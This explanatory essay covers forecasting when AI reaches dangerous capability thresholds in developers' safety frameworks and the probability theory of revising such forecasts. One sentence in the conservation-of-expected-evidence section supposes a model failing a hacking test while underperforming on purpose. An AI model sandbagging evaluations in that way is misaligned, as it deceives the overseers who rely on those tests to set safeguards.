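# Forecasting when AI will reach dangerous capability thresholds, and how forecasters revise those forecasts over a year

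## Capability thresholds and the forecasts made about them

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator says serious new risks begin and stronger safeguards are needed. The most discussed thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which list the abilities a company will test its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

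Safeguards take time to build, so it matters when AI systems will reach a threshold as well as whether they will. A forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a given capability will exist, and forecasters revise it as evidence comes in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and humans checked, reports that surveys, prediction markets and quantitative models had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. Forecasters disagree about how to interpret repeated revisions in one direction. Some think that anyone who keeps moving the same way should have moved the whole distance at once. Others think that steady movement in one direction can be rational, and still others think that most new evidence justifies only a partial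 move.

### Three definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system crosses the lower one when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The main barrier to these weapons at present is a shortage of experts, and a system crosses the threshold when a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists.

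Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for it, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the program's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) uses nearly the same words.

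The threshold for automated AI research is the most elaborate. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat the threshold as met if the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles relative to both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. In this second case, automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling.

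"Doubling the rate" here means making two years' progress in one. If developers in an ordinary year use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, effective scale grows 9-fold. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year.

OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement requires far more, either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a full model generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. On the same illustrative baseline, five years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. A forecast about "automated AI research" therefore means little unless the forecaster specifies which definition it uses. OpenAI also has a High level, which a model reaches when its effect equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer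 as an assistant. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum abilities a model would need for one of the main foreseeable routes by which it could lead to severe harm. Below each level, the company sets an "alert threshold", meant to flag a model if later versions might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Setting this threshold therefore involves a short-range forecast of how fast models will improve. If progress speeds up, models will take less time to go from the alert threshold to the critical level, and Google DeepMind allows for moving the alert threshold or testing more often.

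### What crossing a threshold triggers

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack, it delayed parts of the model's development and release and planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published about three weeks before that judgement, reports that the company had already paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

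Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the lower biological threshold, the company promises to keep or improve its existing protections, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. At the threshold for automated research, it promises to log and analyse all critical internal AI development, fund unconventional security projects, and publish a risk report reviewed by at least one outside expert. Under the higher industry-wide standard, a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by a major state could not do catastrophic damage with the model. Anthropic does not commit to that standard unconditionally, since competitors might ignore it, but it promises to delay development to meet the standard if the company is clearly in the lead.

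At Google DeepMind, an alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If equally capable models with few protections are already public, the company may count that in the model's favour when it assesses misuse risks.

The European Union asks developers for dates as well. Companies can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories of the safety and security chapter define tiers of risk and agree to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on outside surveys and forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions. They send the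 full document with these estimates to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's summary under the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model, but its tables of tiers include no dates.

### Why thresholds are hard to forecast

A good forecasting question has an answer that everyone will accept when the time comes, but questions about capability thresholds mostly lack one. Two careful people could watch the same model and disagree about whether it "significantly" helps a novice, or how many systems count as "many". Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

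The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of amendments to its policy, and in the first half of 2026 it changed two of the thresholds described above. In April it clarified the threshold for AI research, after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A forecast made in March about either threshold therefore referred to wording that Anthropic had replaced by June.

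Each developer tests its own model and decides whether it has reached a threshold. OpenAI calls this decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and explains that some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for AI research, as it then stood, was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind judges its equivalent levels partly by how much its own research has sped up, which outsiders cannot observe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed several of the framework's changes but criticised its reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability". A forecaster of thresholds is therefore predicting both what a model will be able to do and what a company will be willing to announce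 about it. The announcement can come after the model reaches the threshold, or before, since a cautious company may declare a threshold reached when it merely cannot rule it out.

Most forecasters get around this problem by forecasting something they can measure, most simply a benchmark score. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Because of this trend, OpenAI planned as though each new model might reach its High level. That was sensible, but the definition of High contains no score, so even a perfect forecast of the benchmark would not have shown when a model would reach that level. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma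 and colleagues note that models often score near the maximum on leading benchmarks within two years of their release.

The time horizon stays useful for longer because its scale has no maximum. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which introduced the measure, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating task length to the system's chance of success, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter because the required success rate is higher. A long horizon on well-specified software tasks is good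 evidence about automated programming, but much weaker evidence about other capabilities, such as a novice's chances of success in a biology laboratory.

A third sort of stand-in is the purpose-built milestone. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that publishes detailed timelines, uses three. Its Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. No company will ever face the choices that define the first two, so applying them also takes judgement, but each makes a definite comparison. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes close to Anthropic's first condition for automated research. The Automated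 Coder falls short of it, because research also involves choosing what to try and working out what the results mean.

### How to read a timeline

A forecaster can state a timeline as the probability that AI will reach a threshold by some date, as a median date, or as an interval. All three come from the same distribution. The table gives two invented forecasts for one threshold, which a forecaster makes on the same day in December 2026, before and after reading some new evidence.

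| Arrival by the end of | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 11% |
| 2030 | 22% | 30% |
| 2032 | 35% | 50% |
| 2035 | 50% | 66% |
| 2040 | 70% | 80% |
| 2050 | 90% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 10% |

The median date, when the running total reaches 50%, moves from the end of 2035 to the end of 2032. The 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from the end of 2028 to the end of 2050 in the first forecast and is almost the same in the second. The chance of arrival within two years rises from 10% to 11%.

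So the median has moved three years earlier, while the near-term risk has hardly changed. The forecaster took fifteen percentage points of probability out of 2033 to 2050 and put fourteen of them in 2029 to 2032. The revision therefore gives almost no new information to a company deciding whether to have safeguards ready by the end of 2028. Conversely, if the forecaster had shifted ten points from 2029–2035 into the next two years, the near-term risk would have doubled and the median would have stayed at 2035.

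Forecasters prefer medians to averages partly because the event may never happen, as in the table's last row. A forecast that includes this possibility has no average date, but it still has a median if the total probability of the event ever happening reaches 50%.

For a group of forecasters, "median" also means the middle forecaster's answer, which can hide wide disagreement. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from AI-discovered drugs. The median answer was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said about 50% or more, and another quarter said about 10% or less.

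### Who makes the forecasts

Modellers such as the AI Futures Project build quantitative models from trends in computing power, investment and test results, and fill the gaps with judgement. Readers can inspect their assumptions, but changing a single disputed one can shift the result by years. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone who wants to submit them, under written rules for deciding the outcome. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. AGI is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can.

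Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates. The latest large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, from 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, thirteen years earlier than a survey the year before. The same respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116. Framing a question differently, without changing the definition, can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. This makes the thirteen-year shift between the two surveys hard to interpret, although dates forecast by other methods have also moved earlier.

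LEAP's organisers designed it to be easier to check by asking detailed questions whose outcomes can later be verified. It surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy. It also surveys about 60 superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and some 1,400 members of the public. The organisers plan to continue until 2028, which will give a record of how the same panel revises its forecasts. An early summary still misworded one result, giving 23% as experts' probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A forecaster who expected that share to be 23% would enter the same number whether nearly certain or barely confident of it. The institute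 corrected the summary after readers objected.

Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that some leaders expected AGI within one to four years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Leaders have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also raise money on the strength of these forecasts. They often give a date without a probability, which makes it difficult to judge afterwards how wrong they were or whether they have changed their minds.

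## What probability theory requires of a forecaster's future beliefs

Probability theory requires a forecaster's current probability for a claim to equal the average of the probabilities she might later assign to it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The theory still allows her to predict the direction of her next revision, although people often think it forbids this.

### The average of future credences

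A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Let H be the claim that AI will reach some capability threshold by the end of 2030, and let E be the claim that the next major model will pass a certain test. H can come true with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

The probability of two things together equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If P(H|E) stands for the probability of H given E, then

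P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E).

This is the law of total probability. It becomes a rule about future beliefs if the forecaster will update by conditionalization, meaning that when she learns E and nothing more, she adopts her present P(H|E) as her new credence in H. The two conditional probabilities on the right are then the credences she may hold after the test, and the right-hand side is their average, weighted by the probability of each. Her credence today must therefore equal the average of the credences she expects to hold later. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If the test has more than two possible results, the average has more terms.

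Subtracting P(H) from both sides shows that the expected change in credence is zero:

P(E) × [P(H|E) − P(H)] + P(not-E) × [P(H|not-E) − P(H)] = 0.

Unless the test has no bearing on H, one bracket must be positive and the other negative, so a result can count in favour of H only if the opposite result would count against it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the reasoning of witch-hunters, which the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. They took a woman's fear in prison as proof of her guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front. A forecaster would make the same mistake if she became more confident that AI was dangerous when a model passed a hacking test, and also when it failed, because it might be underperforming on purpose. That possibility can make a failed test weak evidence of safety, but both results cannot be evidence of danger.

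When evidence arrives in stages, the rule applies at each stage. Write C(t) for the forecaster's credence in H at time t. Then

expected value of C(t+1), given everything she knows at t = C(t).

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Applying this rule repeatedly shows that a forecaster's expected credence in five years also equals her credence today. Prices in prediction markets should behave the same way. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) models the fair price of a contract that pays out if an event happens, assuming zero interest rates and risk-neutral traders. The price must then be a martingale, since otherwise traders could profit on average by buying whenever they expected it to rise.

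The rule covers credence in one fixed claim, but forecasters also publish other kinds of numbers, such as the probability that AI will reach the threshold "within two years". In a forecast made in December 2026, that phrase means by December 2028. In one made a year later, it means by December 2029. These are different claims, so a forecaster's probability for "within two years" can rise predictably from one year to the next.

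The rule does not apply to a median date either, so a forecaster can expect her median to move without having made a mistake. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that AI will reach the threshold in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will do so in 2050, and expects to learn next year which it will be. Her median is now 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2050, with a weighted average of 2038, so she expects it to move eight years later on average. If the probabilities were reversed, her median would be 2050 and she would expect it to move eight years earlier on average.

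### Predicting the direction of a revision

Even for a fixed claim, a rational forecaster can often say which way her credence will probably move. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a future AI model will be "scary smart", by whatever standard she chooses. If it is, she will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Today, her credence in a catastrophe must therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

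| The model turns out to be | Probability | Credence afterwards | Change | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scary smart | 80% | 50% | +8 points | +6.4 points |
| Not scary smart | 20% | 10% | −32 points | −6.4 points |

She is 80% confident that the model will soon raise her credence to 50%, and she expects her credence to fall to 10% if the model disappoints. Her credence now should therefore be 42%, the average of those two figures weighted by their probabilities. Although she will probably soon be more worried than she is now, moving to 50% in advance would ignore the one-in-five chance that her credence drops by 32 points. She should not wait at 10% until the model appears, either.

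A martingale can combine frequent small steps in one direction with rare large steps in the other, so a forecaster's next revision can be more likely to go one way than the other. The idea that revisions should be unpredictable in direction comes from confusing martingales in general with one kind, the symmetric random walk, in which steps up and down are equally likely and the same size, as in a running count of heads minus tails.

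A credence cannot follow a symmetric random walk for long, because it has to stay between 0% and 100%. If people will eventually learn the answer to the question, the credence must end at 0% or 100%. A forecaster at 95% who will learn the answer tomorrow has a 95% chance of rising 5 points and a 5% chance of falling 95. Someone who thinks a claim is probably true should usually expect the evidence to favour it, and so expect more upward moves than downward ones. Moves are also lopsided on questions with a deadline, since each uneventful month slightly lowers the chance that the event will happen in time. The sizes of the steps can also vary. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* models a price that has no average drift, but whose sensitivity to news can depend on its current level and on the time left before the answer comes out.

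A forecaster's credence can also rise several times in a row. Suppose the model turns out to be scary smart, so she is now at 50%, and she is waiting for the results of a test of its safeguards. She gives an 80% chance to a bad result, which would take her to 55%, and a 20% chance to a good result, which would take her to 30%. The average is again 50%. At the outset, she had a 64% chance (80% × 80%) of rising twice in a row. But the first rise gives her no reason to expect a further rise on average, because her expected next move is zero whatever has happened before. If her credence has risen five times and she expects it to be higher still next year, on average, she should already have raised it.

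These averages use the forecaster's own probabilities. A colleague with better information may correctly expect her probability to rise, and in hindsight people will often see that it moved steadily towards the right answer. Neither shows that she broke the rule, which concerns only what she could have expected at the time.

### How far a credence may travel

Although the rule leaves the direction of a revision open, it limits how likely large revisions can be. Suppose a forecaster's credence is now c, and let q be the probability that it will ever reach x times c. Imagine that she stops revising as soon as it does, and otherwise continues until she learns the answer. Stopping early does not change the average, because the moves she skips would have averaged zero. Her final credence must therefore still average c. It is at least xc in the cases where she reaches the target, and at least zero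 in the others, so

c ≥ q × xc, which means that q ≤ 1/x.

Jean Ville proved a general form of this result in 1939. A credence has at most a one-in-two chance of ever doubling and at most a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold. Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore be at least 50% confident that her estimate will never reach 2%, at least 90% confident that it will never reach 10%, and at least 98% confident that it will never reach 50%.

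The same inequality gives a minimum for her present credence. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that some future model will lead her to raise it to 20%, then to be consistent her credence now must be at least 0.3 × 20% = 6%, so 1% is too low.

The bound matters most for very small credences, where a small absolute change can be a large relative one. A move from 0.01% to 0.1% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it is a tenfold increase, so a forecaster at 0.01% should be at least 90% sure that she will never make it. The same limit applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99% should assign at most a 10% chance to ever falling to 90%, because her credence that catastrophe will not happen would have to grow from 1% to 10%.

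If a forecaster goes from 1% to 10%, something has happened that had at most a 10% probability under her earlier credences. She may have met surprising evidence, or the original 1% may have been careless, and a single jump isn't enough to tell which. If the old number was wrong, she should replace it, and she has no reason to hold the new estimate down for consistency, because the bound limits only what she may expect of her future credences.

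A similar limit applies to repeated swings. If a forecaster is at 20%, the probability that she ever reaches 30% is at most 20/30, or 2/3. To return to 20%, her credence in the opposite claim must rise from 70% to 80%, which has a probability of at most 70/80, or 7/8. One round trip therefore has a probability of at most 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12, or about 58%, and ten round trips have a probability of at most (7/12)¹⁰, or about half a percent. She should therefore think it very unlikely that she will swing between 20% and 30% every few weeks for the next year.

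Dubins' inequality limits the probability that a martingale that cannot fall below zero will rise through a given band a given number of times. For ten rises from 20 to 30, the limit is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The limit for credences is tighter because a credence also cannot exceed 100%. *Optional Stopping for Superhedging Supermartingales* (2026) proves a version that starts from the possible paths of a price and assumes no probabilities. The paper suggests, more speculatively, that real market prices are unlikely to rise through the same band many times.

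Small fluctuations are much less suspicious. Ten round trips between 20% and 21% can have a probability as high as 54%. *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (2014) shows that a martingale can make all the required crossings with high probability if the band narrows as the required number grows. A forecaster who reasons well may therefore make frequent small adjustments to a published forecast, but many wide swings suggest overreaction to news. Researchers can test a long record of forecasts statistically for such excess movement.

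### Trusting one's future self

So far the forecaster has responded to evidence exactly as she planned, but real people cannot be sure that they will. In a 1984 paper, "Belief and the Will", the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that does not depend on any particular method of changing one's mind. His reflection principle concerns what a person should believe now, on the supposition that she will have a credence of r in claim A at some later time t. Her credence in A on that supposition should itself be r:

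P(A | credence in A at time t is r) = r.

Under the reflection principle, a forecaster should treat her future self as an expert. If she does, her credence today will equal the average of the credences she may hold later, so conservation of expected evidence also follows from this principle.

Van Fraassen's original defence was a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 40% and is certain that she will give it 60% next year. Today a bookmaker pays her $40 for a ticket that obliges her to pay $100 if A is true. Next year she buys the ticket back for $60, which she then considers a fair price. She has lost $20 whether or not A is true.

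A forecaster can face a sure loss even if she is unsure of her future credence. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the general version of the argument. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence in A will be 60% next year, but her current credence in A, conditional on that happening, is only 40%. The bookmaker again buys the ticket from her for $40, but the sale is void unless her credence reaches 60%. He also bets her $10 at even odds that it will not. If it does not, she loses the $10 bet. If it does, she wins $10 but loses $20 by buying the ticket back for $60, so she ends up $10 poorer either way.

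Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, stopped relying on bets because they depend on a model of decision-making that may be too simple. He used the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and will update the figure in the morning. Suppose the forecaster's own manual implies that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. The evening figure is then defective, because listeners rely on it as the best available estimate of the morning forecast.

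From this case van Fraassen drew a weaker principle, that a person's present credence must lie within the range of credences she thinks she may come to hold. In the catastrophe example, this rules out any figure below 10% or above 50%, even before the forecaster has decided how likely the model is to be scary smart. He also argued that anyone who conditionalizes automatically satisfies the principle. Briggs reports the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's objection that van Fraassen's argument confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with those she thinks she might reach. A person who will in fact conditionalize perfectly may still doubt that she will.

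Most counterexamples to the reflection principle involve people who have good reason to distrust their later judgement. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will convince him that steering towards the rocks leads to happiness, but he would be foolish to believe it now for that reason. Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one, which comes from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti but know that you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you eat spaghetti on one evening in ten. Your later credence that you ate it tonight will therefore be 10%, which gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

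Van Fraassen's reply to such cases depends on whether the person will still be in control of her judgement. If she will, her integrity commits her to changing her mind only for good reasons, and a warning about a bad influence should help her resist it. If she will not, whatever she says will not really be her opinion, and the principle does not apply. The second part of this reply works well for a drug that destroys judgement, but it is less convincing for tiredness or excitement, which leave people with real opinions that are only somewhat worse than usual.

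Briggs offers a more practical repair. The reflection principle holds in full if a person is certain that she will conditionalize and that what she learns will be true. (The proof also assumes that she knows her own present credences, and that the possible bodies of evidence she might receive do not overlap.) If she lacks that certainty, she should subtract the error she expects:

P(A | credence in A at time t is r) = r − D,

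where D is the average amount by which r will exceed the credence that her evidence then supports. Suppose a persuasive magician is going to tell you how a fair coin has landed. You are 90% sure that he will know the answer, and otherwise he will guess, but you also know that he will convince you completely. If he reports heads, the probability that he is right is 90% plus half of the remaining 10%, or 95%. D is therefore 5 percentage points, and your present credence in heads, supposing that you will later be certain of it, should be 95%.

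A forecaster can make the same correction. If she expects to be at 60% after watching the launch of a new model, but thinks excitement will account for 15 points of that, she should treat the 60% as 45% when she works out her credence today. If she is as likely to underreact as to overreact, and by similar amounts, the errors cancel and she needs no correction. The rule can therefore guide forecasters who make mistakes, as long as they don't expect those mistakes to push their forecasts in one direction on average.

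Someone who makes Briggs's correction may still lose money to the bookmaker, so philosophers have had to explain what the betting argument gets wrong. Briggs holds that vulnerability to these bets reveals self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own beliefs are or will be faulty, and that a person can doubt herself in this way without contradiction. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) rejects the argument at an earlier step, contending that people who violate the principle do not face a "sure loss" when the term is properly defined. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that Briggs's test for distinguishing self-doubt from incoherence sets too high a standard for coherence. Philosophers agree more about the principle itself, which Spohn (2023) says is well known to hold only under restrictions.

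One of Briggs's six cases, adapted from Luc Bovens, resembles the position of many AI forecasters. A scientist at a small university has what looks like strong evidence for a breakthrough, but she knows that most scientists in her position rightly come to doubt their discoveries within three months. According to Briggs, she should become less confident now, before the contrary evidence arrives, if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to judge it well. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who has seen her peers grow more confident, for good reasons, that AI will reach a threshold by 2030, and who expects to follow them, should raise her own credence now.

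## The case for revising all the way at once

If a forecaster can predict how the next year's evidence will change her forecast, she should change it now. People who hold this view suspect that when a forecast drifts steadily in one direction, the forecaster has usually neglected evidence she had from the start. Their best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. In April 2022, Metaculus forecasters had just brought forward their date for a weak form of AGI by about five years. Yudkowsky wrote that to be a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) is to spend your life "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". You made the same move six years before they did, so you can spend your remaining years on "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect".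 He also wondered whether it would be saner for Metaculus to forecast "what this forecast will look like in 3 more years".

Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, quotes this remark and another from 12 May, when the date moved by about the same amount again. DeepMind had just announced Gato, a single model that could handle language and play games. Yudkowsky asked what "strange inputs" other people needed "instead of the empty string", meaning no input at all, to reach conclusions they could have worked out for themselves.

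In the discussion below that essay, Zack M. Davis suggested that the "six years" referred to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. On this reading, AlphaGo had convinced Yudkowsky that deep learning works, while Metaculus forecasters were convinced only by the models of 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, agreed with Yudkowsky about Gato, because DeepMind had only combined published components. But David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, revised his forecast for a different reason. The question required a single system that combined language with game-playing, and he had doubted that any laboratory would bother to build one, even when it could. Gato showed him that one would, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. A large revision can therefore come from the wording of a question, even if the forecaster had judged the technology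 correctly all along.

Yudkowsky's complaint draws on two themes from his earlier essays. One is conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a forecaster should not expect her credence in a fixed claim to rise, on average. The other is a warning against "fighting a rearguard action against the truth", which means giving up a belief only as far as each new piece of evidence forces one to.

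*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* mostly criticises the slogan in its title, but accepts it for people whose doubts rest on one specific obstacle. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will reach some threshold by 2030 if language models can learn advanced mathematics, and a 5% chance if they cannot. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they can, so her forecast is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. If a model then learns advanced mathematics, she should raise her forecast to 60% that day. If she raises it only to 25% and says the real obstacle is long-term planning, she is defending her old doubts with a new objection.

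A commenter on the essay had set tripwires of this kind for himself. When he saw GPT-2, he still gave a 30% chance that the trend of improvement would stop. GPT-3 continued the trend, and then Minerva, a Google language model that could do mathematics, set off what he called his last tripwire. His median date moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035.

### Why people wait for contact

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, has tried to explain why intelligent people fail to learn a lesson they can see coming. He distinguishes what people believe when they reason explicitly from what they believe at gut level. A recruit on his way to war may sincerely say he expects the trenches to be horrible and some of his friends to die, yet the trenches still change his view of war. Everyone knows that they will die, but a patient whose doctor shows her the scans seems to learn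 it again. Both people already had the information, but it was too abstract to affect them much until they saw the trenches or the scans.

Carlsmith noticed the same failure in himself. In 2023 he read a paper in which 25 AI characters in a small simulated town made friends and organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he had not doubted it. Since he had expected almost everything in the paper, he counted the shift as a mistake. He reacted similarly to the chatbots of that period, which surprised him even though they improved about as fast as he had predicted.

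This feeling differs from ordinary surprise, where a forecaster learns something she did not expect and should revise. A forecaster who thinks "it's just as they said it would be" has mostly learned that she had not been using what she knew, though she may still revise a little if she had not been certain of the result. Carlsmith expects many people to make this mistake about whether AI systems are conscious, becoming far more sympathetic to the idea once the systems have charming human faces, even though anyone can predict now that the systems will have them.

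He also found the mistake in his own published numbers. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He also gave a 65% chance that people would by then have built the kind of advanced, goal-directed systems that could cause one. Since the catastrophe he had in mind required such systems, his two figures implied a third:

P(catastrophe | systems exist) = 5% / 65% ≈ 8%.

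He was therefore predicting that he would one day face machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and on average feel about 92% confident that all would be well. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more worried. If he had expected to put the risk at 20%, for instance, his forecast should have been 0.65 × 20% = 13%. Soon after publishing the report, he more than doubled his estimate. He accepts that new evidence may have justified part of the increase, but thinks he may simply have been wrong.

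The correction makes sense only if the later, more frightened judgement is the better one. A nervous flyer may become more frightened on boarding a plane without judging the danger any better. Carlsmith trusts his future self more than his present one on AI, because his future self will have seen much more of it. He adds that this trust has to work in both directions, so if he expects some future system to turn out less alarming up close than it seems from a distance, he should be less worried today.

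### Writing the revisions down in advance

A forecaster can extend Carlsmith's check on his own figures to any forecast of a fixed claim. She lists the results she might see over the next year, defined so that exactly one of them will occur. For each result, she imagines that it is already in the news and writes down the credence she would then have in the claim. She then averages these credences, weighting each by the probability of its result. If the average differs from her published forecast, she has a reason to revise the forecast today.

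Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Anthropic will announce, by the end of 2028, that its models have met the company's threshold for automated AI research. She knows that next year a laboratory will publish a trial in which AI systems and teams of human researchers work on the same projects. The figures here are invented.

| Result of the trial | Probability | Credence afterwards | Probability × credence | Credences that would fit a 25% forecast |
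|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems match the human teams | 35% | 70% | 24.5% | 45% |
| AI systems fall somewhat short | 40% | 35% | 14% | 20% |
| AI systems fall far short | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | | 41% | |

Her own figures imply that her forecast should be 41%. If she stays at 25%, the trial has a 75% chance of raising her forecast, and her expected revision is 16 points upward. This is the kind of drift Yudkowsky complains about. Once she moves to 41%, her expected revision is zero, and the trial has a 65% chance of lowering her forecast.

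In this example, revising "all the way" means moving to 41%, not to the 70% she would reach if AI progress kept impressing her or the 35% she would reach after the most likely result.

The gap between 25% and 41% shows that her numbers are inconsistent, but not that the published forecast is the wrong one. The last column gives one set of later credences that would justify 25%. To keep her forecast, she would have to expect to put the chance of an announcement at only 45% if AI systems matched human research teams. She may decide that 45% is right, since the company makes the announcement and may be slow about it. If she finds it absurd, as Carlsmith found his 8%, she should raise the forecast.

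People often reveal these conditional credences without noticing. Someone may say that the chance of AI catastrophe is below 0.1%, but that she will take it more seriously when a leading scientific journal publishes the argument. If such a paper would raise her estimate above 1%, and she sees a 10% chance of one appearing in the next few years, her views already imply a chance of catastrophe above 0.1%.

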